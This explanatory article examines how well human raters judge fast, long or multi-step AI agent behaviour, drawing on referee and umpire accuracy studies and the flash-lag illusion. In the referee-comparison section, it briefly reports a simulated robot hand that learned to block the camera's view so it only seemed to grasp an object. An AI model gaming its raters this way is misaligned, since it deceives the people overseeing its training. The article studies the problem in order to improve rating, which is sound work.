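# How well people can judge fast, multi-step behaviour by AI agents, and which replay tools help

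## What a rater of agent behaviour has to do

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as moving a robot's joints, pressing buttons in a video game, or opening files and running commands. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for how well the agent did. Its developers can instead ask people, called raters, to judge its behaviour, and then train it on their judgments. This is called feedback-based training. Agents often act too fast for a rater to follow, or for too long for a rater to remember everything they did, and if the rater misreads what happened, the agent is trained on that mistake. Sports referees face similar difficulties, and researchers have measured their errors for decades, with and without replay.

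### The training loop

The agent attempts a task, producing a run, which is the full sequence of its actions and observations (research papers often write "trajectory"). A rater scores the run, or watches two clips, short pieces of video cut from runs, and picks the better one. Agents need far more practice than anyone could watch, so a second model, the reward model, learns from these answers to predict how raters would judge behaviour they have not seen. The agent then practises while the reward model scores it, and training shifts it towards behaviour with higher predicted scores. Raters judge a little of the new behaviour, and the process repeats.

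*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early demonstration. Its agents controlled eight simulated robots and played seven Atari games. Raters, mostly contractors, saw two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and answered "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". They were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only by events they saw in it. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The researchers counted ties as an even split in the training data and discarded "can't tell" answers.

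Raters needed little preparation. For the robot tasks, they got a few lines of guidance each. The Hopper, a one-legged robot, was above all supposed to move its "centre" (the joint closest to the pointy end) to the right. For the Atari games, raters were instructed to play the game themselves for five minutes first, because short clips often give a newcomer little idea of what a game is about.

With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the task's true reward. In Atari, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did about as well as agents trained on error-free answers computed from the game's score, or slightly worse. On Qbert, though, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of that game confuse people. They had also noticed that raters took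 a while to work out the situation in very short clips, whereas with longer clips the judging time grew roughly in line with clip length. So they used the shortest clips for which judging time still grew this way.

### Who judges agents in 2025 and 2026

Those agents were tiny by today's standards, and human raters now have a smaller role. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. They describe the usual grader for language-model agents as automatic, such as a set of software tests or a language model that checks the work against a rubric (a list of written criteria). Firms such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell practice environments as well.

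Models now also do some of the clip comparison. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the 2017 procedure but uses a model that reads images, instead of a person, to choose between the clips. In *ArenaRL* (2026), a model compares two whole runs of an agent twice, with the order swapped the second time, because such judges tend to favour one position.

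People still do the work of the 2017 contractors most visibly in robotics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour. It describes people comparing runs, scoring them moment by moment, taking over the controls when a robot is about to err, and judging whether a computer-generated video of an attempt ends as the real attempt would have. Human verdicts are expensive, but the survey treats them as the labels closest to the task's intended goal, so researchers use them to train cheaper automatic checkers.

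A few human judgements can shape much of a robot's training, so one rater's misreading can have a large effect. In *CLIFT*, a humanoid-robot project by Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), people compared 100 pairs of runs. A vision-language model proposed several step-by-step scorings of each run, and the team kept the scorings that ranked the runs most nearly as the people had. A reward model trained on those scorings then graded the robot's practice through two further cycles, each with 100 runs per task, without being updated itself. Success rates rose to nearly 100%.

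Some projects use people's votes to rank agents. In *CoArena* (2026), users choose blind between two runs by agents that operate a computer, and *DSArena* (2026) does the same for complete data analyses. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that paid workers still help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but doesn't say how much of this work they do. So people still rate agents, but much of their work is now calibrating automatic judges or checking their answers.

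### Three meanings of "fast"

Raters complain about speed in at least three situations that have little in common, and a tool that helps in one may not help in the others.

Some motion is too quick to see. A foot can land or a finger can slip off a cup in a fraction of a second, and the rater has to say whether contact happened or which of two events came first. Slow motion is the obvious remedy, and an extra camera may help.

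An agent can also act too often for anyone to respond to each action, even when every movement is easy to see. Christiano and colleagues used robot clips that contained 15 to 60 steps in a second and a half, and their Atari agents made about 15 choices a second. A rater who takes four seconds to answer falls about 60 choices behind. Judging the clip as a whole avoids this problem, but then nobody can tell from the verdict which step deserved it. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. Wan and colleagues describe finer-grained alternatives, including "reward sketching", in which a person draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the timeline of a recording to mark how near the robot is to its goal in each frame.

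Other runs are hard to judge because of their volume rather than their speed. The Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at normal speed, against about five hours of rating. Even a single run can contain too much for a rater to review easily. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing the work of junior investment bankers, on tasks that take a banker five hours on average. Raters have to check the resulting spreadsheets and slide decks against a rubric of, typically, about 100 criteria. Slow motion is useless here, and raters instead need help finding the parts that matter. The rating platform in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lets people mark the few key moments of a long task, such as picking up a key or opening a door. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026),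 a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a system that trains the agent to collect snapshots as evidence, so that the judge need not read the full log.

### Misses, false alarms and d′

A rater's percentage accuracy can be very misleading. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, the agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge who answered "met" every time without opening a file would be 66.3% accurate but catch no faults.

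Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this by counting two kinds of error separately. A miss passes a real fault. A false alarm reports a fault that is not there. Take an invented rater who judges 200 clips, half of them faulty:

| | Rater calls a fault | Rater passes the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty clips | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
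| Sound clips | 10 (false alarms) | 90 (correct passes) | 100 |

The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate 0.10. Two different things produce these numbers. Sensitivity is how well the rater tells faulty clips from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence the rater wants before calling a fault. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

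Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For this rater z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, which gives d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A rater who guesses has a d′ of 0. With equal numbers of faulty and sound clips and no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to about 84%. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and sound clips.

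Suppose a second, stricter rater catches 90 of the 100 faulty clips but also flags 20 of the sound ones. For this rater, d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, exactly as before. The two raters are equally good at telling faulty clips from sound ones and differ only in their criterion. Telling the first rater to be stricter would produce results like the second rater's, with fewer misses and more false alarms but no improvement in d′. A better camera angle might raise d′.

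The criterion matters more when faults are rare. If only 50 clips in 1,000 are faulty, the first rater catches 40 and raises 95 false alarms, so most of the faults this rater reports are not real. The stricter rater catches 45 and raises 190 false alarms.

Asking raters which of two clips is better avoids much of this problem, because they don't have to decide how bad is bad enough. This may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues found people more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores. Raters can still favour the clip on the left or choose "tie" too readily.

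### Errors that average out, and errors against what?

Counts of misses and false alarms don't show whether raters make mistakes on the same clips. Random errors vary from rater to rater and tend to cancel out when ratings are combined. If five raters each independently misjudge 20% of clips, their majority vote is wrong on only about 6%. Voting doesn't remove systematic errors, because most raters make the same ones. If the camera's position makes a clip look faulty to nearly everyone, the vote is no better than a single rater, and training the reward model on more such labels will only reinforce the mistake.

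The 2017 reward model allowed for careless answers by treating one in ten as random, but it did not allow for raters who all share the same bias. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), made a related distinction between mislabelling and a rater whose aims differ from the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater penalised the agent for dying, but the game's score does not. Human labels failed in that game while labels computed from the score succeeded, partly because of this difference and partly because the game is very sensitive to labelling mistakes.

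A rater who thinks that dying is bad play is wrong only if the game's score is the right answer. Every accuracy figure needs a reference decision, the answer that counts as correct, which can come from an instrument, a test or a panel of experts. Dücker and colleagues had two practising investment bankers judge each of 2,464 criteria independently, with a senior reviewer to settle disagreements and correct mistakes. The two bankers agreed 92.1% of the time, so even specialists with the files open disagreed on nearly 200 criteria. A reference can also depend on something raters can't see. The standard versions of the simulated-robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because torque isn't visible on video.

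### Why compare raters with referees

Referees are trained to judge bodily movement within seconds, and other people later check their decisions, often frame by frame. They are useful here because their calls can be compared with reference decisions from video panels or ball-tracking instruments, whereas a rater's label usually goes into training and nobody looks at it again. Referees also face versions of all three difficulties, since some contacts are too brief to see, many players act at once, and they have to stay alert through a long match.

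The comparison with referees probably makes raters look better prepared than they are. Referees know detailed rules, have spent years watching people move, and have usually played the sport themselves. The contractors of 2017 had a sentence or two about each task and had to be told where the robot's centre was. But raters face no crowd, don't have to keep a match moving, and may answer "can't tell", which a referee can hardly do when players appeal for a penalty.

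Refereeing and rating differ more in what happens after the call. Players learn what a given referee doesn't penalize, but nobody trains them directly on the referee's calls, and they still have to beat an opponent. An agent trained on human feedback may have no goal other than a high score from a reward model that predicts its raters' judgments. If raters consistently miss some fault, training can push the agent towards it. This happened with a simulated robot hand, which learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

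## How accurate referees are without replay

Professional officials who decide at full speed without replay get roughly 75% to 95% of their checked decisions right. Much of that spread depends on which decisions were checked and who or what supplied the reference decision, rather than on the officials.

### Offside at two World Cups

In football, an attacker is in an offside position if they are nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender when a team-mate plays the ball. An assistant referee runs along the touchline, tries to stay level with that defender, and raises a flag if an offside attacker takes part in play. The assistant must judge where two running players were at the instant of a kick elsewhere on the pitch, which is much the same problem a rater faces when watching very quick motion.

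Helsen, Gilis and Weston (2006), in *Errors in judging "offside" in association football*, used digital video to analyse 337 offsides from the 64 matches of the 2002 World Cup. They reported an error rate of 26.2% overall and 38.5% in the first 15 minutes of matches. Wrongly raised flags made up 86.6% of the errors, and missed offsides the other 13.4%.

Assistants did much better in 2006, but how much better depends on the cases counted:

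| World Cup | Cases counted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Flags raised | 58 of 222 | 26.1% |
| 2006 | Flags raised | 24 of 240 | 10.0% |
| 2006 | Attacker within 2 m of the second-last defender, flag or no flag | 26 of 342 | 7.6% |

The first two rows use the same definition, so a difference in counting doesn't explain the drop from 26.1% to 10.0%. Neither row includes missed offsides. An assistant referee who raised the flag only when the attacker was five metres clear would score almost perfectly on this measure while missing most offsides.

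The last row does include misses. Its 26 errors are 17 wrong flags and 9 offsides that the assistants did not flag. It also leaves out the easy cases, in which the attacker was a long way from the defender. Even so, its error rate is lower, because the denominator also includes the many close situations in which the assistant rightly kept the flag down. Adding 658 situations in which the attacker is plainly onside and the assistant rightly does nothing would lower the rate further, to 2.6% (26 errors in 1,000), without changing any of the original decisions.

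The headline error rate for 2002, 26.2%, probably rests on a subset of the 337 offside situations that Helsen and colleagues analysed. If the 58 wrong flags were 86.6% of the errors, there were 67 errors in all, which is 26.2% of about 256 situations but only 20% of 337.

### Baseball umpires on every called pitch

Baseball has a much fuller record, because cameras track every pitch. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, and a "ball" if it missed. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that major-league umpires called 92.83% of these pitches correctly in 2025, judged against the tracking data. That was the highest rate yet, with about 11 wrong calls a game.

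The average combines two very different tasks. FanGraphs separates out the "shadow zone", the band within one baseball's width of the edge of the strike zone on either side, and compares the major leagues with the minor leagues:

| Called pitches, 2025 | Major-league umpires | Minor-league umpires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the shadow zone | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Correct everywhere else | 99.73% | 99.71% |
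| Share of pitches in the shadow zone | 39.5% | 36.4% |
| Correct overall | 92.8% | 93.1% |

Major-league umpires were more accurate than minor-league umpires on both close and clear pitches, yet they scored lower overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arose here because minor-league pitchers have worse control and hit the edges of the zone less often, so their umpires get more easy calls. The minor leagues also let teams challenge calls that year, which made their umpires look slightly more accurate. Ranking raters of AI agents by raw accuracy can mislead a developer in the same way if some raters received easier clips.

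Umpires can also raise their overall accuracy without seeing pitches any better, by leaning towards "ball", because about 68% of the pitches they have to call are outside the zone. In 2025 the league tightened its standard for grading umpires, and they responded by calling more balls. Their accuracy rose outside the zone and fell by 1.7 percentage points inside it, and their overall accuracy reached a record high. At least part of that gain looks like a change in how readily they call a ball (their criterion) rather than in how well they tell balls from strikes (their sensitivity).

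These rates cover every called pitch. Umpires' error rate is much higher on the calls that teams choose to challenge. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reported that more than half of the calls challenged in 2026 were wrong.

### Football's voting panels

No instrument can measure whether a tackle was a foul, so the English Premier League has a Key Match Incidents Panel, set up in 2022-23, that votes on penalties, red cards, disputed goals and similar decisions from every match. According to the league, the panel has three former players or coaches, one representative of the league and one of Pro Ref, the organisation that runs refereeing in England. They watch clips of each incident together, discuss it, and vote on whether the referee's original call was right. They vote separately on the video assistant referee (VAR), who checks replays during the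 match. The percentage of on-field calls judged correct therefore covers referees' decisions before any replay.

The league released running totals during 2024-25, after 11, 20 and 25 rounds:

| Rounds played | On-field decisions correct, 2024-25 | Same stage of 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89% | 82% |
| 20 | 87% | 84% |
| 25 | 86% | 85% |

In November the referees seemed to have improved by seven percentage points. By February the improvement was down to one.

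The reported figures for 2025-26 are error counts, which don't give an accuracy rate without the total number of decisions. Thairath Online's *During International Break, Review of Premier League Referees Errors* (2026) gives 54 errors by late March, ten more than at the same stage a year earlier, but this total includes mistakes by both referees and video officials. MyJoyOnline breaks it down into 18 video errors, 25 on-field errors and 11 wrong decisions about second yellow cards.

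Referees made the correct call in about 47 of 56 incidents (84%) in the first two rounds of the 2026-27 season, according to the Premier League. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 72% to 91%. Later rounds have been uneven. Sports Mole's *VAR is not the problem, English officials are* (2026) reports that the panel found six on-field errors in Round 10, equalling the record for a single round.

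Premier League referees know that a colleague with replays will check their biggest calls, and this may affect their decisions. The second-tier Championship had no video review in 2023-24, and its own panel found 1,363 of 1,592 decisions correct, or 85.6%, according to The League Paper. That is very close to the Premier League's figures for the same season, so knowing that calls will be checked may not affect accuracy much, although the two panels may have applied different standards. Scotland's panel found 90.3% of on-field decisions correct, according to the Scottish FA's *VAR Independent Review Panel IRP update*.

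These percentages depend on the mix of cases as much as the offside figures do. The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026) lists every incident from the opening round with the panel's votes. Officials got 26 of 29 right, or 90%. Nine of the 29 were handball appeals that the referee turned down, and the panel agreed with the referee on all nine. Without those hopeless appeals, officials were right on 17 of 20, or 85%.

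### Why a vote is a weaker reference than a measurement

A tracking system locates the ball independently of the umpire's call, but the panel knows the referee's decision and gives it weight in subjective cases (Robertson, 2026, *Premier League Key Match Incidents panel has now ruled on Newcastle United*). This is a reasonable way to treat referees, but it biases the measurement of their accuracy in their favour, since a borderline call tends to count as correct whichever way it went.

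The five panellists discuss each clip before they vote, so their unanimity on 27 of the 29 opening-round calls is weaker evidence that the answers were clear than five independent judgements would be. The investment bankers who supplied the reference decisions for Dücker and colleagues worked separately, so their 92% agreement is stronger evidence. One of the two split votes was about a penalty that Brighton didn't get against Aston Villa. Four panellists thought the referee was wrong and one thought the referee was right. The call was recorded as an error, but it might not have been with a couple of different former players on the panel.

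The panel reviews only incidents on a list agreed by the league and Pro Ref, drawn from what observers pick out in the stadium and in later analysis. If nobody noticed a foul, it can't count as a miss. Baseball's cameras, by contrast, also record the pitches nobody complained about.

A referee's measured accuracy depends partly on how an error is defined. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains how its grading of umpires changed in 2026. It used to mark a call wrong only when the error was nearly certain. Now it applies the league's new official zone with no margin, and measures the ball over the middle of the plate instead of the front. Dropping the margin adds about 1.5 errors per 100 calls, and the new zone adds roughly another 0.5, so an umpire who makes the same calls as the year before scores about two percentage points lower. The Premier League allows a margin for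 offside by drawing thicker lines, which gives attackers the benefit of the doubt.

But a definition like this is public and applies the same way to every case, so an analyst can correct for it, which isn't possible with a panel's shifting sense of what a foul is. For many questions about agents, such as whether a robot handled a cup carelessly, a panel is still the only reference, so the panel's uncertainty carries over to any accuracy figure based on its judgments.

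### What moves accuracy

The closeness of the call affects accuracy far more than any other factor in these data. The same umpires, on the same evenings, dropped from 99.7% to 82.2% accuracy when the pitch was near the edge of the strike zone.

The gap between major-league and minor-league umpires is tiny by comparison, with major-league umpires only 0.6 percentage points more accurate on close pitches. But both groups are trained professionals, so this gap is almost no guide to how a novice would do. Between 2008 and 2025, major-league umpires' accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on pitches inside the strike zone and 7 on pitches outside it. The tracking system could show them which calls they had missed, and that feedback probably helped, though the league may also have picked better umpires. People who rate AI agents seldom get such feedback on which of their labels were wrong.

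The 2002 and 2006 data showed no effect of an assistant referee's position on the accuracy of offside calls. In 2002, assistants stood on average 0.81 metres ahead of the offside line when they were right and 0.77 metres ahead when they were wrong. Helsen and colleagues pointed to the flash-lag effect, an illusion in which a moving object seems to be ahead of its true position, and concluded that a bad viewing angle was not the main cause of the errors. The distances don't show whether the assistant's own running makes judgement worse.

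In Australian football, umpires may judge more accurately when they are controlling play. The AFL reports that independent assessors found 93.8% of the free kicks awarded by field umpires correct, but only 89.7% of those awarded by an umpire who was not controlling play at the time. The league coaches umpires to make such calls only when they are completely sure, and attributes the lower accuracy to harder and less obvious incidents. Neither percentage accounts for fouls that went unpunished.

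The 2002 assistants made significantly more errors in the opening 15 minutes than in any other 15-minute period, even though fatigue ought to make officials worse as a match goes on. Perhaps they needed time to adjust to the speed of the players. If raters also need time to adjust, a few practice clips at the start of a session could help more than shortening the session, although a 90-minute match is a poor guide to a full day of labelling.

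A home crowd may also sway a referee, so that errors tend to favour the home side. Raters may be biased in a similar way if they know which company's agent they are watching.

### What to expect from a rater

A trained, attentive person should judge clear cases correctly nearly every time, as umpires do. It seems reasonable to expect 85% to 93% accuracy on an ordinary mix of easy and hard cases, and about 75% to 82% on close ones. Accuracy can be lower when the question is what kind of contact occurred rather than where something was. Elite referees who watched filmed tackles judged about 61% correctly. Random guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time.

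A project's mix of clear and close comparisons is also likely to change during training. Early on, one clip may show a robot walking and the other a robot lying on its back. Later both robots walk, and the rater has to say which walks better. A rater with an umpire's accuracy on clear and close cases would be right 98% of the time if 10% of the comparisons were close, but 86% of the time if 80% were close. The developers would see their labels get worse even though the rater had not changed.

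Some of those extra errors do little harm in training, because it hardly matters which of two nearly equal clips a rater prefers. In sport, by contrast, a few centimetres can decide a match. Errors in training are more worrying when the difference between clips is large but hard to see, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

The officials' accuracy is probably a rough upper limit for a crowd worker who sees a clip once at full speed, because officials have much more training. The gap could be smaller if the worker can rewatch the clip, or compares two clips side by side instead of judging one alone. Developers can measure the gap by mixing in clips whose correct answers they already know, as long as they score the close calls separately.

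## Why fast motion is misjudged in consistent directions

Assistant referees at the 2002 World Cup wrongly flagged offside far more often than they missed it. If the only problem were that close calls are hard to see, the two kinds of error should have been closer in number. Many researchers blame the flash-lag effect, in which a moving object appears ahead of its true position. But how readily an official flags also affects which error is more common, and the two causes are hard to separate.

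### How the illusion works

In the standard experiment, a bar moves steadily across a screen. As it passes the middle, a second bar flashes exactly in line with it, and most people see the moving bar ahead of the flashed one. The physicist Donald MacKay described a version of this in 1958, and the psychologist Romi Nijhawan offered the first explanation in 1994, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Trick of the eye*.

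An offside decision has the same ingredients. The attacker is the moving object, and the team-mate's kick is the brief event. The assistant has to judge where the attacker was at the kick, and sees the attacker too far forward. The size of the error is easy to estimate:

displacement = speed × lag

If an attacker runs at 7 metres per second and the lag is 50 milliseconds, the attacker appears 35 cm ahead of their true position (7 × 0.05 = 0.35 m). An attacker who is 20 cm onside then looks 15 cm offside, and the assistant referee wrongly raises the flag. An attacker who is 20 cm offside looks 55 cm offside, which makes the correct call easier. The illusion should therefore add wrong flags without adding missed offsides. A defender running the other way at the same speed would also appear displaced, bringing the total error to 70 cm.

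The lag varies, though 50 ms is a fair middle value. Giancani, Chemla and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Origins of the Flash-Lag Effect Distortions*, moved a bar at 6.6 degrees of visual angle per second while volunteers stared at a fixed point. On average, the bar seemed 0.45 degrees ahead of the flash, a lag of 68 ms. Just after the bar crossed the vertical midline of the volunteers' view, the effect shrank to 0.17 degrees, or 26 ms. For the runner at 7 m/s, those lags give displacements of 48 cm and 18 cm. In some other positions the effect almost vanished, and for a few people it reversed.

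The marking event also has to be short. *Neuroimaging evidence of visual-vestibular interaction accounting for perceptual mislocalization* cites earlier studies in which the illusion weakened as the flash lasted longer, with an upper limit on flash duration somewhere between 80 and 500 ms.

### Three explanations of the lag

Nijhawan explained the flash-lag effect as extrapolation. Signals from the eye take time to reach the brain, so the brain shifts a moving object forward to where it should be by now. It can't do this for an unexpected flash. Simple extrapolation implies that people should still see the object overshoot if it vanishes at the moment of the flash, but *Motion Extrapolation in the Central Fovea* reports no flash-lag effect in that case. Supporters of extrapolation reply that the sudden disappearance produces a strong signal, which corrects the overshoot.

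Other researchers proposed that the brain processes moving objects faster than flashes. If so, people asked which came first should tend to judge a moving object's event as earlier than a simultaneous flash. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences* reports that they don't.

The remaining account, postdiction, is that the brain works out where the object was at the time of the flash from what it sees during the next roughly 80 ms. That explains why the illusion disappears when the motion ends at the flash and is at full strength when the motion begins at the flash. But Khoei, Masson and Perrinet (2017) point out in *The Flash-Lag Effect as a Motion-Based Predictive Shift* that people should then also see the moving object change speed, which nobody has reported.

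Both extrapolation and reconstruction may be at work. *Position representations of moving objects align with real-time position* found brain activity that placed a moving object further along than signals from the eye could yet have shown, which favours extrapolation. *Dynamic predictive coding* describes experiments in which an object suddenly reversed. People who responded quickly showed signs of extrapolation, and those who responded more slowly showed signs of reconstruction. If the object keeps moving, every account predicts an error in the same direction.

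### Tests against the viewing angle

The main rival explanation for offside errors is that the assistant referee is not quite level with the last defender and so sees the players from a misleading angle. This can lead the assistant to flag a player who is onside or miss one who is offside, depending on where the assistant stands and which player is nearer. Supporters of this view objected that Helsen and colleagues had misunderstood it and had tested it on unsuitable data. The reply, *Helsen, Gilis, and Weston (2006) do not err* (2007), disputed only that the viewing angle was the sole major cause.

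In *Interpretation and application of the offside law by expert assistant referees*, Gilis, Helsen and colleagues (2009) tested 70 international assistant referees on a pitch seven weeks before the 2006 World Cup. Teenage players staged the situations, with one passer, one defender, and one attacker running at 12 to 14 km/h. Each assistant judged offside for 30 passes, and the researchers took the correct answers from video frozen at the moment of the pass.

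| Defender | Wrong flags when the attacker was onside | Misses when the attacker was offside |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 186 of 851 (21.9%) | 36 of 193 (18.7%) |
| Running the opposite way to the attacker | 294 of 888 (33.1%) | 25 of 160 (15.6%) |
| Both | 480 of 1,739 (27.6%) | 61 of 353 (17.3%) |

With a lag of 50 ms, an attacker at this speed would seem about 18 cm too far forward, and a defender running the other way would double the error to 36 cm. The results fit that pattern, since most of the imbalance came from trials with a running defender. When the defender stood still, the two error rates were close.

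The test provides much less evidence about viewing angle, because the attacker and defender crossed shoulder to shoulder, so an assistant a little out of position saw almost the same picture as one exactly level. Wrong flags were the more common error whether the assistant stood ahead of the line, on it or behind it, so the lean towards them can evidently arise without a bad angle. The angle could still matter a great deal in matches, where the two players may be many metres apart across the pitch.

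Gilis and colleagues also showed 68 of these assistants computer animations in which they controlled the attacker's position exactly:

| Attacker's true position | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels behind the defender | Onside | 9.9% |
| 10 pixels behind | Onside | 23.6% |
| Level | Onside | 60.4% |
| 10 pixels ahead | Offside | 11.3% |

Assistant referees made twice as many errors when attackers were 10 pixels onside as when they were 10 pixels offside. When the players were level, the referees did worse than chance. But the animations were crude, running at only six or eight frames per second, and 10 pixels was about 1.8 m on the drawn pitch, so the error rates are a poor guide to real matches.

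The illusion probably contributes to the wrong flags, on top of whatever habit the assistants had of flagging when in doubt. Such a habit would also produce too many wrong flags, but it doesn't easily explain why they became more common when the defender ran the other way or the animation ran faster. The same officials also showed almost no bias in either direction when they judged from match video whether an offside attacker had become involved in play, which doesn't depend on position at an instant.

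Another possible explanation is that assistant referees watch the passer and then look to the attacker, who has moved on by the time their eyes arrive. Eye-tracking gives little support to this idea for top officials. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which five international and five national assistants all looked mostly at the offside line. The international assistants were right 83.5% of the time and the national assistants 74.5%, although both groups looked in much the same places before the pass. But in another study in the review, eight lower-level referees moved their gaze from the player with the ball towards the receiver and defender as the pass approached, so gaze shifts may matter more for people with less training.

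Not every study finds too many offside flags. *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons* lists several in which top-class assistants made more misses. In *Influence of Video Speeds on Visual Behavior and Decision-Making*, amateur assistants leaned towards misses at the fastest video speed, where the illusion should have been strongest. Wühr, Fasold and Memmert showed untrained people still pictures in *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays*, and these viewers leaned towards "not offside". A still picture has no motion to extrapolate, so that lean must come from something else, most likely the viewers' criterion for calling offside.

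### Tennis balls near the line

If line judges see a ball too far along its path, they should call "out" too often. David Whitney and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, checked 4,457 points from Wimbledon in 2007 and found 83 wrong calls. In 70 of them, the judge had called "out" for a ball that was in, according to Los Angeles Times' *Blame the referee's brain*. At Wimbledon in 2008, 69% of the errors were wrong "out" calls. UC Davis' *In, Out or a Visual Illusion?* adds that three trained observers each watched every play and also used replays. These counts may exaggerate the bias if more of the close balls landed in than out, because judges then had more chances to call "out" wrongly.

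George Mather reached a different conclusion in *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008). From calls that players had challenged, he found that line judges could place a bounce with an uncertainty of less than 40 mm, and that the ball's motion caused no significant error. New Scientist's *McEnroe Had a Point* (2008) gives the sample as 1,473 disputed points and reports that Mather did find a bias, but of only millimetres.

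The offside formula predicts much larger errors than tennis line judges make. Shots other than serves averaged 83 km/h (23 m/s) in the ball-tracking records used in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, a 50 ms lag would shift the ball's perceived position by more than a metre, and line judges don't make errors that large. This is probably because a bounce abruptly changes the ball's own path, marking where it landed as well as when, whereas a kick on the other side of the pitch marks only the moment at which the assistant referee must judge offside.

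Almog and colleagues also show that officials' bias can depend on whether players can challenge their calls. They compared men's professional matches before and after players gained the right to challenge. Officials called 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in" before the change and 49.0% after it. Wrong "in" calls on balls that landed just outside rose by 8.6 percentage points, and wrong "out" calls on balls just inside fell by 4.1 points.

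The officials' eyesight presumably hadn't changed, so this looks like a shift in their criterion. They had a reason to shift it, because a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and if a replay overturns the call, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or play it again. However, the tournaments before and after the change were not all the same, and in events with data from both periods, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically clear. Still, the direction of an official's errors seems to reflect both what they see and which mistake they would rather avoid.

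### Limits on timing and attention

Some errors come from having to attend to two places at once. *Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer* (Hüttermann, Noël and Memmert, 2017) measured the angle between the passer and the defender, as seen by the assistant referee, for 355 offside flags in Germany's top division. 11% of flags were wrong when the angle was under 40 degrees (33 of 302), compared with 30% when it was above 40 degrees (16 of 53).

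Ten of those assistants then took a laboratory test in which they counted certain shapes in two places at once. They could do this reliably when the places were up to about 37 degrees apart horizontally and 29 degrees vertically. A 24-inch monitor viewed from 65 cm is about 44 degrees wide, so a rater could miss one of two simultaneous events at opposite edges of the screen. Sitting further back would reduce the angle, and the assistants did better when the play was further away.

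Other limits concern time and the number of objects. Khoei and colleagues give the delay before the eyes start to follow a moving image. The rest are approximate textbook values from simple laboratory tasks:

| Task | Approximate limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Telling which of two signals came first | 20 ms apart | Practised observers, simple flashes or clicks |
| Starting to follow a moving image with the eyes | 90 ms | Image starts to move across the retina |
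| Starting to shift gaze to a new place | 200 ms | Target appears suddenly |
| Tracking several objects at once | About four | Identical dots moving among other dots |
| Noticing a second target after a first | Often fails 200 to 500 ms later | About ten items a second, shown in one place |

Ordinary video at 30 frames per second shows a new picture only every 33 ms, so it can hide timing differences that a practised observer could otherwise detect. The attentional blink, a failure to notice a second target soon after a first, may matter more to raters. At the pace of the 2017 Atari agents, a rater who has just spotted one mistake could overlook a second one made three to seven choices later. Experience with fast sport may not help much, since tennis players did no better than other people on a test of the attentional blink in *Enhanced Temporal but Not Attentional Processing in Expert Tennis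 Players*.

### Whether training removes the bias

Practice with feedback makes officials more accurate. In *Perceptual-cognitive skills in offside decision making* (Catteeuw, Gilis and colleagues, 2010), ten elite assistant referees completed four training sessions, with 80 video clips and 80 animations in total. Ziv and colleagues report that the assistants' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78%, while a control group of national referees stayed at about 63%. The trained assistants looked in the same places as before, so a change in where they looked doesn't explain the improvement. Neither group was biased towards flagging offside wrongly in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether training removes that bias.

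*Expert perception and performance in offside decision making* offers better evidence on that point. Ten assistant referees completed four online training sessions, and eight others had no training. The trained group became more accurate and raised fewer wrong flags, both on screen and on the pitch. They also got better at remembering where the attacker had been, while the control group didn't. The groups were tiny, but the transfer to the pitch is encouraging for anyone who wants to train raters online.

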